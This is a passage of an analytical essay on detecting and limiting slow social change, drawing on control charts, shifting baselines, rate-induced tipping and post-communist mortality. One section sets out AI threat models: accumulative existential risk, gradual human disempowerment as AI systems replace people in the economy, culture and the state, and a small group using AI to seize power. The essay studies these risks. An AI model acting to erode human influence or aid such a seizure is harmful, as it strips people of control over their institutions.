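The approvals are hard to interpret because dishonesty paid slightly better than honesty. An approver earned 4 per cent of each approved estimate, or 56 cents for $14. A computer checked one estimate in ten and imposed a $5 penalty for approving a bad one, an average cost of 50 cents. So someone who knew that an estimate was inflated could still expect to gain 6 cents by approving it. Gino and Bazerman changed the payments in later studies to deal with this problem. The table shows the share of $14 estimates that each group approved:

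| Study | Participants | How approvers earned money | Gradual rise | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | More for approving higher estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | As in study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 73 | As in study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | 75 | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

In study 2, participants then made their own estimates and were paid for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The gradual rise seemed to have changed how much money people saw in the jar, though their guesses stayed well short of $14. In study 3, people in the gradual group also decided faster and formed fewer words related to cheating when they filled in incomplete words. The paper concluded that they had not noticed part of the drift.

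These numbers are now weak evidence. Many Co-Authors, a website that records who handled the data behind papers co-written by Francesca Gino, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Max Bazerman, her co-author, never had the raw data. In February 2025 he wrote there that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original result, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. FORRT's *Failed replications*, a list drawn from a database of replication attempts, also includes the paper and records one attempt, which failed.

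Because it failed to replicate, the experiment that most directly tests whether people notice drift as readily as a jump no longer supports either answer. A separate experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, found that people cheated at double the rate when their opportunities to cheat grew gradually. But those participants knew what they were doing, so the result has more to do with ratcheting than with noticing drift.

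### Weather that people stop mentioning

Field evidence is stronger. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, asked how long unusual weather has to last before people stop treating it as unusual. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted those about the weather, by county and week. They then compared these counts with how far local temperatures departed from the 1981–1990 average for the same place and week.

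Some counties had warmed considerably since the 1980s while others had hardly changed, and a county could have warmed in March but not in October. This variation let Moore and colleagues separate the effect of the current temperature from the effect of the temperatures people had recently experienced. They also controlled for rain, humidity, cloud cover and the number of Twitter users.

People tweeted more about the weather in an unusually cold winter week, but this effect disappeared if their county had had similar cold for more than five years in a row. Interest in unusual heat during hot, humid weeks seemed to fade even faster, although those estimates are less precise. People appeared to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the period two to four years earlier.

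Extreme temperatures continued to worsen people's mood long after they had stopped remarking on the temperature. Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that contained no weather words and found that extreme temperatures still made them more negative after five to ten years of repeated exposure. This is evidence against the explanation that people stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners or warmer coats, and the weather no longer bothered them. If the same thing happened with employment, complaints about a shortage of jobs could die down while people without jobs were as badly off as before.

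The two-to-eight-year window works like the re-centred range with a ten-year average. If the climate warms by 0.05 degrees a year and people compare each year with the weather about four years before, every year seems 0.2 degrees too warm. Over a century, the total warming is 5 degrees. People who judge this way can notice the speed of a change but hardly its total size.

Moore and colleagues ran a more careful version of this calculation on 40 climate simulations of the United States under a high-emissions scenario. The warming by 2100 is very large relative to a fixed baseline of 1981–2010, but relative to the moving baseline it stays only slightly above zero, and the weather would seem cooler than normal in an average of 26 per cent of years.

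A tweet shows only what someone thought worth mentioning. A person can stop remarking on hot summers and still know, from the news or thermometer records, that summers have become hotter. National Geographic's *2024 was the hottest year ever* reports that researchers have ample evidence of baselines shifting between generations, but that it is unclear how much people normalize change within their own lifetimes.

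### Three generations of fishers

In *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California*, Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) directly tested Pauly's idea that each generation takes the fish stocks of its youth as normal. They interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in a part of Mexico where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years, and asked which species and fishing sites had once been abundant and were now depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young ones.

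Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day as young fishers had on theirs. Few of the young fishers realized that large species had ever been common, even though people who remembered this were still fishing the same waters.

Part of the difference is unavoidable, since someone who has fished for fifty years has had more time to watch a species disappear. The survey therefore shows that knowledge of the loss did not pass from old to young, but it does not show that anyone forgot what they had seen. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* avoids some of this problem by using a fixed period. Older fishers still tended to recognize a larger relative decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

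The ecologist Masashi Soga told National Geographic that younger people are also typically less likely to notice changes in rainfall or temperature. Most of the studies behind this come from lower-income countries, and many were of farmers. Soga suspects that the effect is stronger in richer countries, because the weather matters less directly to people's lives there.

The example of the fishers suggests that slow rate limits can make a change harder to notice. At 1 percentage point a year, the fall in employment from 60 per cent to 20 takes forty years, about one working life. By the end, most people who were adults when employment was 60 per cent have retired. A lower cap gives each generation more time to respond, but it also spreads the change over more generations, so each sees less of it. At 0.25 points a year, the same fall takes 160 years, and nobody alive at the start sees the end.

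### What a control chart detects

When a statistical office measures a variable every month, people can check the records for slow drift instead of relying on memory. Factory machines have slowly gone out of adjustment for a century, and engineers have worked out how long different methods take to detect a small change.

The simplest method is the *Shewhart chart*, which the American engineer Walter Shewhart devised in 1924. The operator first measures the process while it is working properly, to find its average and standard deviation, σ. The operator then checks each later reading on its own, and the chart signals if that reading is more than 3σ from the original average.

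A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time. E. S. Page, a British statistician, published it in 1954. For a variable that might rise, the operator keeps a running total S. With xₜ for the new reading, μ for the original average, and everything measured in units of σ, the rule is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (xₜ − μ) − k).

The chart signals when the total, S, exceeds a threshold, h. The *allowance*, k, absorbs small random deviations, so the total keeps returning to zero while the process is stable. A second total does the same for falls. With the common settings k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting 1σ rise in the true average adds about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total at each reading, so the total passes 5 after roughly ten readings.

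Statisticians compare charts by their *average run length*, the average number of readings before a signal. The Shewhart figures below follow from the normal distribution, and the CUSUM figures are the standard ones in Douglas Montgomery's textbook *Introduction to Statistical Quality Control*.

| Lasting shift in the average | Shewhart chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
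| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With monthly readings, a Shewhart chart takes an average of 44 months to detect a shift of 1σ, while a CUSUM takes about 10 months and also gives fewer false alarms. For very large shifts, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster because a single reading is enough to trigger it.

Both charts compare every reading with the same μ, and the CUSUM's advantage depends on this. If the variable rises steadily by 0.3σ per reading, without noise, its deviations from μ are 0.3σ, 0.6σ, 0.9σ and so on, and the CUSUM total exceeds 5σ at the seventh reading. If each reading is instead compared with the previous one, every deviation is 0.3σ. This is less than the allowance of 0.5σ, so the total stays at zero and the chart never signals, even after the variable has risen by 100σ. The chart now acts as a rate limit, and a rise of 0.3σ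 per reading is within that limit.

The fixed average doesn't have to be a target. A country could let employment fall at up to 1 point a year and still run a CUSUM from the 2025 average, only to tell people how far employment has fallen. That would give it a fixed reference for detection without the drawbacks of a fixed limit. When the chart signals, people would have to review the change, and they might decide they like it.

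These charts suit social statistics less well than machine parts. The run lengths are calculated by assuming that successive readings vary independently around a stable average, and employment figures do neither. They rise and fall with the business cycle, so a chart set to catch a small structural decline would signal in every recession. Tracking more variables also makes false alarms more frequent. One CUSUM gives a false alarm every 465 months on average, but 100 independent ones would together give one about every five months, and officials might learn to ignore the alarms.

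The operator can also move the fixed reference. After a signal, operators usually find the fault, repair it and restart the chart. If they restart it at the new average without repairing anything, they have moved the reference, as NASA did with O-ring erosion.

### When people see the change and still can't stop it

Better monitoring helps people notice slow drift, but it doesn't ensure that they can stop it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a reason to worry that they may not be able to. She distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which a very capable AI system causes a catastrophe through one abrupt and obvious event, from *accumulative* risk, in which AI systems cause many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, loss of trust and economic instability. These disruptions interact and weaken a society's ability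 to recover, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

A rate limit is well suited to decisive risk because it blocks sudden jumps. It is much less suited to accumulative risk, because every disruption can be slow and the damage comes from how they combine. Each variable can move at a permitted speed while the margin in the response-time condition shrinks for reasons the caps don't cover. Level limits on single variables have the same problem, since unemployment might become dangerous at 30 per cent in a society with trusted institutions and at 12 per cent in one without them. But Kasirzadeh's account also depends on disruptions outpacing repair. Societies recover from many shocks, and whether AI would weaken that ability is an empirical question.

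In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues describe how people could slowly lose influence without any final shock. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well partly because all three need people. People influence these systems openly by voting and shopping. They also have influence that nobody had to design, because the systems depend on their work. A government, for example, can't do much without the cooperation of its soldiers and clerks. If AI systems can replace people in these roles, people lose this second kind of influence.

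Firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper or better. Wages then make up a smaller share of income, and people who lived on them have less to spend. This gives businesses more reason to make what other businesses and AI systems will buy, and less reason to make what most people want.

Culture has depended on people to write the songs, tell the jokes and pass on the ideas. This has limited how destructive it can be, since an idea that ruins everyone who holds it tends to spread badly. AI systems could take over much of the writing and selecting, and people might come to rely on them for company. Ideas could then spread because they suit AI systems or hold attention, with less of a check on whether they are good for people.

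States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to keep its citizens content. It might keep elections and courts but respond less and less to what voters ask for.

Oil-rich states provide some evidence on that last point. Rulers funded by oil depend less on taxpayers, and political scientists have long suspected that this makes them less accountable, but the size of the effect is disputed. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

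People could notice the drift and still not stop it. Suppose a firm that keeps its staff spends 100 to make a product, and a firm that replaces them spends 80. Once competitors sell at 85, the first firm loses money on every sale at that price, whatever its owners think about the future of work. A country that forbids the replacement has a similar problem if its neighbours allow it. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy, culture and the state affect each other. People normally use the state to correct the economy, and culture to put pressure on the state. Both become harder when people are losing influence over all three at once.

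Any society that loses influence as it waits has less time to respond than the simple condition suggests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human influence over government starts at 100 and falls by 2 points a year, and that below 50 people can no longer reverse the trend. If a response always takes ten years, they can wait until year 15 to begin. But people with less influence probably need longer to get anything done. If the response takes ten years at full influence, and proportionally longer as influence falls, they have to begin before year 12, even though the cap on the rate of change is the same.

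### Whether aligned AI systems would prevent it

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected soon after the paper appeared. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user or owner intends. People could then ask their AI systems where events were heading and what to do about it, and have the systems act for them. He was more worried that a small group might use AI to seize power, which could happen much faster.

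This is a good objection to the assumption that people become less able to respond as they become less useful. With honest and capable advisers, people could get better at detecting problems and planning a response even as they stop doing paid work, which would shorten the response time.

Kulveit answered this line of argument in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complained that people often move the hard part of the problem somewhere else, like the pea in a shell game. They say that the state will correct the economy, or that future AI systems will find a solution, without explaining why either would still answer to ordinary people. A shopkeeper's loyal AI adviser can tell her that small shops are losing influence, but it can't give her the votes or money to change that, and her competitors have loyal advisers too.

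That reply seems right about coordination but weaker on ownership. Many people who do no paid work today, including pensioners, keep both their income and their votes. If people own the AI systems, or hold claims on what the systems produce, they still direct production through their spending. It is unclear whether such claims would last for decades once the holders had nothing else to bargain with. The example of pensioners doesn't show that the claims would last, because pensioners have always lived among workers who expect to grow old and need the same protection.

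The dispute is partly about which variable to limit. If Greenblatt is right, the share of adults in paid work could fall a long way without any loss of human influence. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, paid work gives people influence as well as income, and they would lose bargaining power even if their lost wages were replaced. Limiting the fall in employment therefore can't reliably protect influence on its own, and there is no agreed measure of influence to limit instead.

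### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

Employment data show how the two limits would behave in practice. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The paper sorts occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Software development and customer service rank high, and nursing aides rank low.

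Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 per cent, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 per cent. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, it fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak. To separate the effect of AI from troubles at particular employers, the researchers compared young people in more and less exposed jobs within the same firms and found a relative decline of 13 per cent. They revised this to 16 per cent in November 2025, and in August 2026 they reported that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

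Whether and when each limit would have been exceeded depends on the number chosen for it. The calculation below assumes that the gap grew evenly from zero in November 2022 to 13 per cent in July 2025, or about 4.9 percentage points a year. The real growth was less regular, so the dates are rough.

| Limit on the gap | First signal |
|---|---|
| Level limit of 5 per cent | Around the end of 2023 |
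| Level limit of 10 per cent | Around the end of 2024 |
| Rate limit of 2 points in any 12 months | Spring 2023 |
| Rate limit of 5 points in any 12 months | None by July 2025 |

The strict rate limit signals first, after about five months, when the change would have been very hard to tell from noise. The looser rate limit allows the whole decline, because 4.9 is just under its threshold of 5. Both level limits signal eventually. If the 13 per cent of August 2025 and the 19 per cent of August 2026 are comparable, the gap widened by 6 points in that year, and the looser rate limit would have signalled in 2026. The two figures come from different versions of the analysis, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

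Limits on national employment would not have detected the job losses among young workers. Suppose 3 million people aged 22 to 25 had worked in the most exposed jobs, in a country with 270 million adults. Losing 13 per cent of those jobs would lower the share of adults in paid work by about 0.14 points. Ordinary monthly noise could hide a drop that small. The drop would also not come close to breaking a limit that kept the share between 55 and 65 per cent, or one that capped its change at 1 point a year.

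People would also have argued about the cause of any signal. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022, which made it more expensive for technology companies to expand. Many had overhired during the pandemic. A tax change that year also stopped American companies from deducting their software development costs immediately. Some of the decline in exposed jobs seems to have begun before many employers were using AI for much.

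Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The decline remained when they excluded technology firms and when they excluded jobs that people can do from home. Comparing workers within the same firm should also remove the effect of any shock that hits all of the firm's staff equally. But higher interest rates could make a firm stop hiring juniors in particular, and the comparison wouldn't fully remove that effect.

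Other data show less disruption. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in the occupations they studied. The Yale Budget Lab found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. These results don't directly contradict the payroll data, since a decline among the youngest workers in some occupations can be too small to show in a broader average.

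Whatever caused the gap, more than two and a half years passed between when it began to open, around the end of 2022, and the first detailed account of it, in August 2025. That is close to the three years that the earlier employment example allowed for telling a trend from ordinary ups and downs. This was also an unusually favourable case, because researchers were already looking for the effect and had monthly records on millions of workers.

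A fixed reference would have made detection faster, but someone would have had to choose it, and late 2022 is a questionable choice because the hiring boom for young software developers was then at its peak. Some of the later fall from that peak is a return to normal. A 2019 reference would make the decline look smaller and delay its detection. The level limit detects drift better than the rate limit because it measures change from a starting point, so people who disagree about the starting point can also disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

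## Good endpoints reached by harmful transitions

Comparing a variable with its starting point shows how far it has moved, but not what happened to people along the way. *Transition harm* is harm that occurs during the move from one acceptable state to another and is absent from both. People in a country might live comfortably with 60 per cent of adults in paid work, and also with 20 per cent, but the fall from one level to the other could still harm many of them.

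### Where the harm comes from

Sometimes the variable leaves its acceptable range before it recovers. Suppose a country of 10 million people replaces its old hospitals with a better system. The annual death rate rises from 8 per 1,000 to 10 for two years while staff learn to run it, then falls to 4. The transition causes 40,000 extra deaths, and afterwards the new system saves 40,000 lives a year. A ceiling of 9 that applies at all times would forbid the reform and lose the lives it would later save. A ceiling that officials check only after five years would permit it, but would also permit a reform that raised the rate to 30 for two years and caused 440,000 extra deaths. The totals aren't enough to decide whether even the milder reform is right, because the people who die during it aren't the ones it saves.

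A change in one variable can also push a different variable out of range. Suppose employment falls from 60 per cent to 20 and the state eventually pays everyone a good income, but the payments start years after the layoffs. Poverty meanwhile raises the death rate from 8 to 9.5. A limit on the level of employment doesn't cover those deaths, and a ceiling on the death rate covers them only if someone included the death rate among the variables to be limited. A cap on how fast employment falls helps if it slows the layoffs enough for the payments to start in time.

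In other cases, every gradual route to the better state is dangerous, whatever the speed. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Either side is safe if everyone uses it, but any mixture is deadly. A ceiling on road deaths would have ruled out a gradual switch, while a check on deaths only after the switch was complete would have allowed it. A rule that let 1 per cent of drivers change sides each day would have kept drivers on both sides for over three months. Sweden instead cleared most traffic off the roads and had everyone change sides early that morning.

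### When slowing down reduces the harm

Let D be the total distance a variable has to move, v its speed, and h(v) the harm done per year at that speed. The transition takes D/v years, so the total harm is

h(v) × D/v.

A slower transition does less harm each year but takes more years. Total harm falls only if the annual harm, h(v), shrinks more than in proportion to the speed of change, v.

Suppose employment falls by 40 points at a rate of 2 points a year, and the fall causes 1,000 deaths a year. The table shows total deaths at that rate and at half that rate, under three assumptions about what the deaths depend on.

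| Deaths per year | Total at 2 points a year | Total at 1 point a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grow with the square of the speed | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Grow in proportion to the speed | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Don't depend on the speed | 20,000 | 40,000 |

A rate limit saves lives only under the assumption in the top row. In the middle row, it spreads the same number of deaths over twice as many years. In the bottom row, it doubles the number of deaths, as a gradual switch would have done on Sweden's roads.

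### Rate-induced tipping

The argument for a rate limit is much stronger when there is a speed above which a system breaks down. If someone slides a bowl slowly along a table, a ball resting in it moves along too, but if they jerk the bowl, the ball climbs over the rim. The ball would stay in a bowl at rest anywhere on the table, so someone who checked only the positions would find them all safe.

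Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, call this *rate-induced tipping*: a system fails to follow a stable state that moves but never disappears. Their simplest example is

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ.

Here x is the state of the system, λ is an outside condition that changes over time, and μ is a fixed positive number. In social terms, λ might be the amount of work that machines have taken over, and x the state of the institutions that have to adapt to it.

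When λ is fixed, the system is at rest where the right-hand side is zero, at x = −λ − √μ and x = −λ + √μ. The lower point is stable, because x returns to it after a small disturbance. The upper point is a threshold above which x grows without limit. Raising λ moves both points down by the same amount, so every value of λ has a stable state at the same distance from the threshold.

Now let λ rise at a steady speed r, so that λ = rt. Define y = x + λ, which gives the system's position relative to the two moving points. Since λ adds r to the rate of change,

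dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

This has a resting point only where y² = μ − r, which requires r ≤ μ, so the *critical rate* is μ. Below it, the system follows the moving stable state at a constant distance. Above it, dy/dt is positive everywhere, and the system crosses the threshold from any starting point.

When μ = 1 and λ is held fixed, the system has a stable state at y = −1 and a threshold at y = 1. In the table's runs, the system starts at the stable state and λ rises slightly slower or slightly faster than the critical rate.

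| Time | y when r = 0.99 | y when r = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| 30 | −0.10 | 2.4 |
| 31 | −0.10 | no longer finite |

The two speeds differ by 2 per cent, and the results look similar for the first 20 units of time. The slower system can then continue indefinitely, however far λ moves, but the faster one diverges at about time 30.4.

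A system can exceed the critical rate for a short time and still recover. At r = 1.01 the system doesn't pass the threshold at y = 1 until about time 29.4, and if λ stops rising before then, the system returns to its stable state. At r = 2 it passes the threshold after only about 1.6 time units. So people who exceed a critical rate slightly may have plenty of time to notice and stop, but they have less time the further they exceed it.

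A sufficiently narrow level limit also prevents this kind of tipping. As long as y is between −1 and 1, the equation makes x fall or stay still, so y can't rise by more than λ does. The system starts 2 units below the threshold, so it can't cross if λ's total rise is limited to, say, 1.9, even if the whole change happens at once. A rate limit is needed only when the total change is too large to make safely in one jump.

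### Recovery time

Ashwin and colleagues also give a simpler model that looks much like the response-time condition, r × τ < m. Suppose the stable state moves at a speed v, and the system closes the gap at a pace proportional to its size, with a recovery time T. The system then trails the stable state by v × T. If it breaks down once the gap reaches R, it is safe as long as

v × T < R.

The recovery time here is how long the system itself, such as a pension fund, takes to adjust its payments, not how long voters and officials take to decide.

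The speed v is the speed of the *stable state*, which can be much higher than the speed of the variable that a rule limits. Suppose that for every point by which employment falls, a pension fund has to cut its yearly spending by 3 units to stay in balance. The fund's recovery time is five years, and it collapses when spending is 12 units too high. If employment falls by 1 point a year, the excess spending approaches 3 × 5 = 15 units and the fund collapses after about eight years. The critical rate is 0.8 points a year, although the fund could afford a lower level of employment once it had adjusted. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2023), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, make the general point that a slow outside change can still be too fast if the stable state is very sensitive to it.

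Several systems seem to respond to how fast conditions change, not only to how much. Some nerve cells tolerate a very high voltage if it builds up slowly, but fire if it rises quickly. Peat soils may suddenly release their carbon if the air warms faster than some critical rate. Such failures can be reversible or irreversible. In a reversible one, the system moves far from its original stable state and then returns to it. That is a transition harm in the strict sense, since someone who looked only at the beginning and the end would see nothing wrong.

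### Tipping at a critical level

Other systems have a level beyond which no nearby stable state exists. A small change to the example shows the difference:

dx/dt = x² + λ.

When λ is below zero, this has a stable state at x = −√(−λ). When λ is above zero, the right-hand side is always positive and x grows without limit. If λ starts at −1 and rises by 0.01 per unit of time, it reaches the critical level of zero after 100 units. If it rises by 0.0001, that takes 10,000 units. The slower change delays the failure but can't prevent it unless someone uses the extra time to stop λ from rising. Wieczorek and colleagues give the example of shallow lakes, which lose their underwater plants when nutrients pass a critical concentration.

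The right limit depends on what causes the failure. If a society can't function with fewer than 30 per cent of adults in paid work, only a floor under employment prevents the failure, and a rate limit only delays it. If a society could function at any level of employment but can't adjust to a change of more than 1 percentage point a year, it needs a rate limit, because a floor would either let employment fall dangerously fast or rule out a good outcome. Many real systems probably have both a critical level and a critical rate. The same question arises for proposals to limit global warming.

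Random shocks can also push a system over a threshold, so it is unwise to run close to the critical rate. In the example with μ = 1, the moving system settles 2√(1 − r) below its threshold. At r = 0.75 this distance is 1, and the system recovers from a sudden shock of 0.3. At r = 0.99 the distance is only 0.2, and the same shock pushes it over the threshold.

### Why critical rates are seldom known beforehand

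People usually check whether a condition is safe by holding it steady and seeing what happens. This can reveal a critical level but not a critical rate, because when only the rate of change is dangerous, every steady condition is safe. If a region has lived well for decades with 40 per cent of adults in work, that is good evidence that 40 per cent is sustainable, but no evidence of how fast another region could safely reach that level.

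Calculating the critical rate from small disturbances is also risky. Near the stable state in the first example, the recovery time is 1/(2√μ), and the threshold is 2√μ away. Putting these into the condition v × T < R gives a critical rate of 4μ, four times the true value. The estimate is too high because the pull back towards the stable state weakens as the system moves away from it. A regulator who measured how quickly employment recovers from mild recessions could make a similar mistake.

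The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. Ashwin and colleagues show that it is μ − y₀² for a system that starts a distance y₀ above the midpoint between the stable state and the threshold. With μ = 1, a system that a shock has pushed to y₀ = 0.8 can tolerate a speed of only 0.36. A rate limit that is safe in a good decade may therefore be far too loose after a war or a banking crisis. Wieczorek and colleagues note that in systems with more variables, the boundary between safe and unsafe starting points can be a fractal.

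The distance by which a system lags behind its stable state may give some warning of tipping. In the example, the lag is 0.5 at three quarters of the critical rate and 1 at the critical rate, so increasing the rate by a third doubles the lag. People who increased the rate in stages might notice the lag growing disproportionately and stop. But they would need to know where the stable state currently is, and nobody can observe the arrangement that a society would settle into if change stopped today. Wieczorek and colleagues say that some of the statistical warning signs researchers use for critical levels may also appear before rate-induced tipping, though those signs have not proved fully reliable even for critical levels.

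### Polanyi on enclosure

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi compared the speed of change with the speed of adjustment when discussing the English enclosures. Landowners fenced off common land and often turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and the wool trade eventually employed many of the people who had lost their fields. In the meantime, landowners pulled down houses and emptied villages.

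From the 1490s to the 1640s, the English Crown tried to restrain enclosure. Later historians called its laws useless because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that slowing a change can be worthwhile even if nobody can stop it, because the rate of change is "often of no less importance than the direction of the change itself". The effect on people depended on whether they could find new work as fast as they lost their old work.

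As a simple model, suppose the share of adults in paid work has to fall from 60 to 20 per cent, and each year society can provide a new livelihood, such as a pension or a share in profits, for 1 per cent of adults. If employment falls by 1 point a year, nobody has to wait for a new livelihood. If it falls by 2 points a year, the number of people waiting grows for 20 years, until it reaches 20 per cent of adults, and then takes another 20 years to clear. In a country with 8 million adults, that adds up to 32 million person-years without a livelihood, compared with 48 million if employment falls by 4 points a year. Everyone has a livelihood by year 40 in all three cases, so the faster falls reach the same endpoint but do much more harm along the way.

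In this model, harm starts when change outpaces adjustment and grows steadily from there, with no tipping point at which something collapses. Society can prevent the harm by slowing the change or by adjusting faster. A society that could provide for 2 per cent of adults a year could safely let employment fall twice as fast. Polanyi credited the Crown with both slowing enclosure and relieving its victims.

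Polanyi's evidence that the Crown succeeded in slowing enclosure is weaker than the idea itself. He concedes that the laws against enclosure never seem to have seriously obstructed it. Juries were full of the landowners' own servants, and a lord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across his pasture so that it counted as a ploughed field. England avoided the ruin Polanyi thought possible, but we can't observe what would have happened without the laws.

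Readers still disagree about how to use the argument. CIPS's *The Rate of Change and the Role of the State* (2025) suggests that scholars of international political economy seldom take it up. Law & Liberty's *Polanyi Among the Postliberals* treats it as the book's central argument and stresses that Polanyi wasn't against markets or economic growth. The essay adds that slowing economic change also has drawbacks, which admirers of Polanyi often ignore.

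### The rise in deaths after communism

Joseph Stiglitz, the economist who wrote a foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, thought Russia had repeated the mistake. In his view, rapid reform destroyed the old ways of coping with hardship before new ones existed.

Life expectancy at birth for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to below 58 in 1994, and took about two decades to return to its 1990 level. Premature deaths, meaning deaths before old age, rose by 68 per cent over the same four years, from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000 men, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. In Latvia they rose by 63 per cent. Estimates of the total number of extra deaths depend on the countries and years they cover. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* estimates ten million between 1990 and 2000 for all the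 former communist countries of Europe, and attributes many of them to acute stress.

It is much harder to establish whether the *speed* of reform caused these deaths. *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009) compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. It counted a country as a mass privatizer if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state enterprises to private owners within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to firm insiders. After adjusting for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and other differences, the paper reported that mass privatization was associated with a 12.8 per cent rise in male death rates.

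They suggested unemployment as one link between privatization and deaths, since male unemployment rose by 56 per cent with mass privatization. They also found that the association between the two was weaker where more people belonged to a church, union or other social organization. Where more than 45 per cent did, it was no longer statistically significant. This would fit the idea that the same pace of change does less harm in a society with more ways to adjust.

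Even if the estimate is right, 12.8 per cent is only about a fifth of the rise in Russia. The definition of mass privatization also combines speed and method. A country that sold its factories quickly to experienced outside owners might have had a different result.

### The dispute over the national figures

The economist John Earle and the political scientist Scott Gehlbach tried to reproduce the finding in a letter to the Lancet, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They concentrated on the former Soviet Union because the original study found no positive correlation in central and eastern Europe. They recoded the measure of mass privatization to match its published description, allowed a year or two for a policy to affect deaths, and allowed each country its own long-term trend in mortality. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the correlation,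 and any two removed it. With two-year delays and separate trends, privatization appeared to lower mortality.

In a longer paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) also looked at regions within Russia and found no evidence that privatization had raised mortality in the early 1990s. They found little support for the idea that privatization raised mortality by increasing unemployment.

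In *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) reached a similar conclusion from the same data. Part of their argument, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, is that Russia announced its programme in December 1992 and finished it in June 1994, so privatization can't explain deaths in 1992 and can explain few in 1993. Mortality had also begun to rise before the reforms, in the late 1980s, after falling in the middle of the decade during Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol. Some of the men who died in the early 1990s may have been heavy drinkers whom the campaign had kept alive for a few more years.

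Good Authority's *Did Post-communist Privatizaton = Mass Murder?* (2010), a post by a political scientist who disclosed that Gehlbach was a friend, summarizes two replies from Stuckler and colleagues in defense of their methods. They said that workers' stress rose in anticipation of privatization, so harm could come before the policy and it was wrong to assume a delay. They also considered it inappropriate to control for long-term trends when mortality was fluctuating as never before in peacetime.

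The reply about anticipation is plausible, since people do worry about losing their jobs. But it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because deaths before, during and after privatization could all count in its favour. Both sides have a point about trends. Leaving them out can make privatization appear responsible for a decline that had other causes, while including them over a short, turbulent period can absorb part of a real effect. The argument continued for years, and Gerry (2012), in *The journals are full of great studies*, again rejected the claim after modelling the data differently. Because the result depends so heavily on reasonable choices of method, it is weak evidence for a rate limit.

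Critics also often cite Poland, which introduced *shock therapy*, a sudden move to market prices, without Russia's rise in deaths. The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* notes this in recounting the Economist's criticism. Poland's experience counts against the view that all fast reform kills, but less against the narrower claim about privatization, because Poland sold its large state firms more slowly than it freed prices.

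### Fast and slow towns

Comparing towns within one country avoids many of these difficulties, since the towns share a government, a currency and a history. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compares 20 towns in European Russia where a single enterprise dominated employment. In ten, at least 90 per cent of the enterprise's shares became privately owned within two years. In the other ten, less than half did in any two-year period. The researchers matched each rapidly privatised town with a slowly privatised one that had been similar before the reforms in population, health services, pollution, mortality and other respects.

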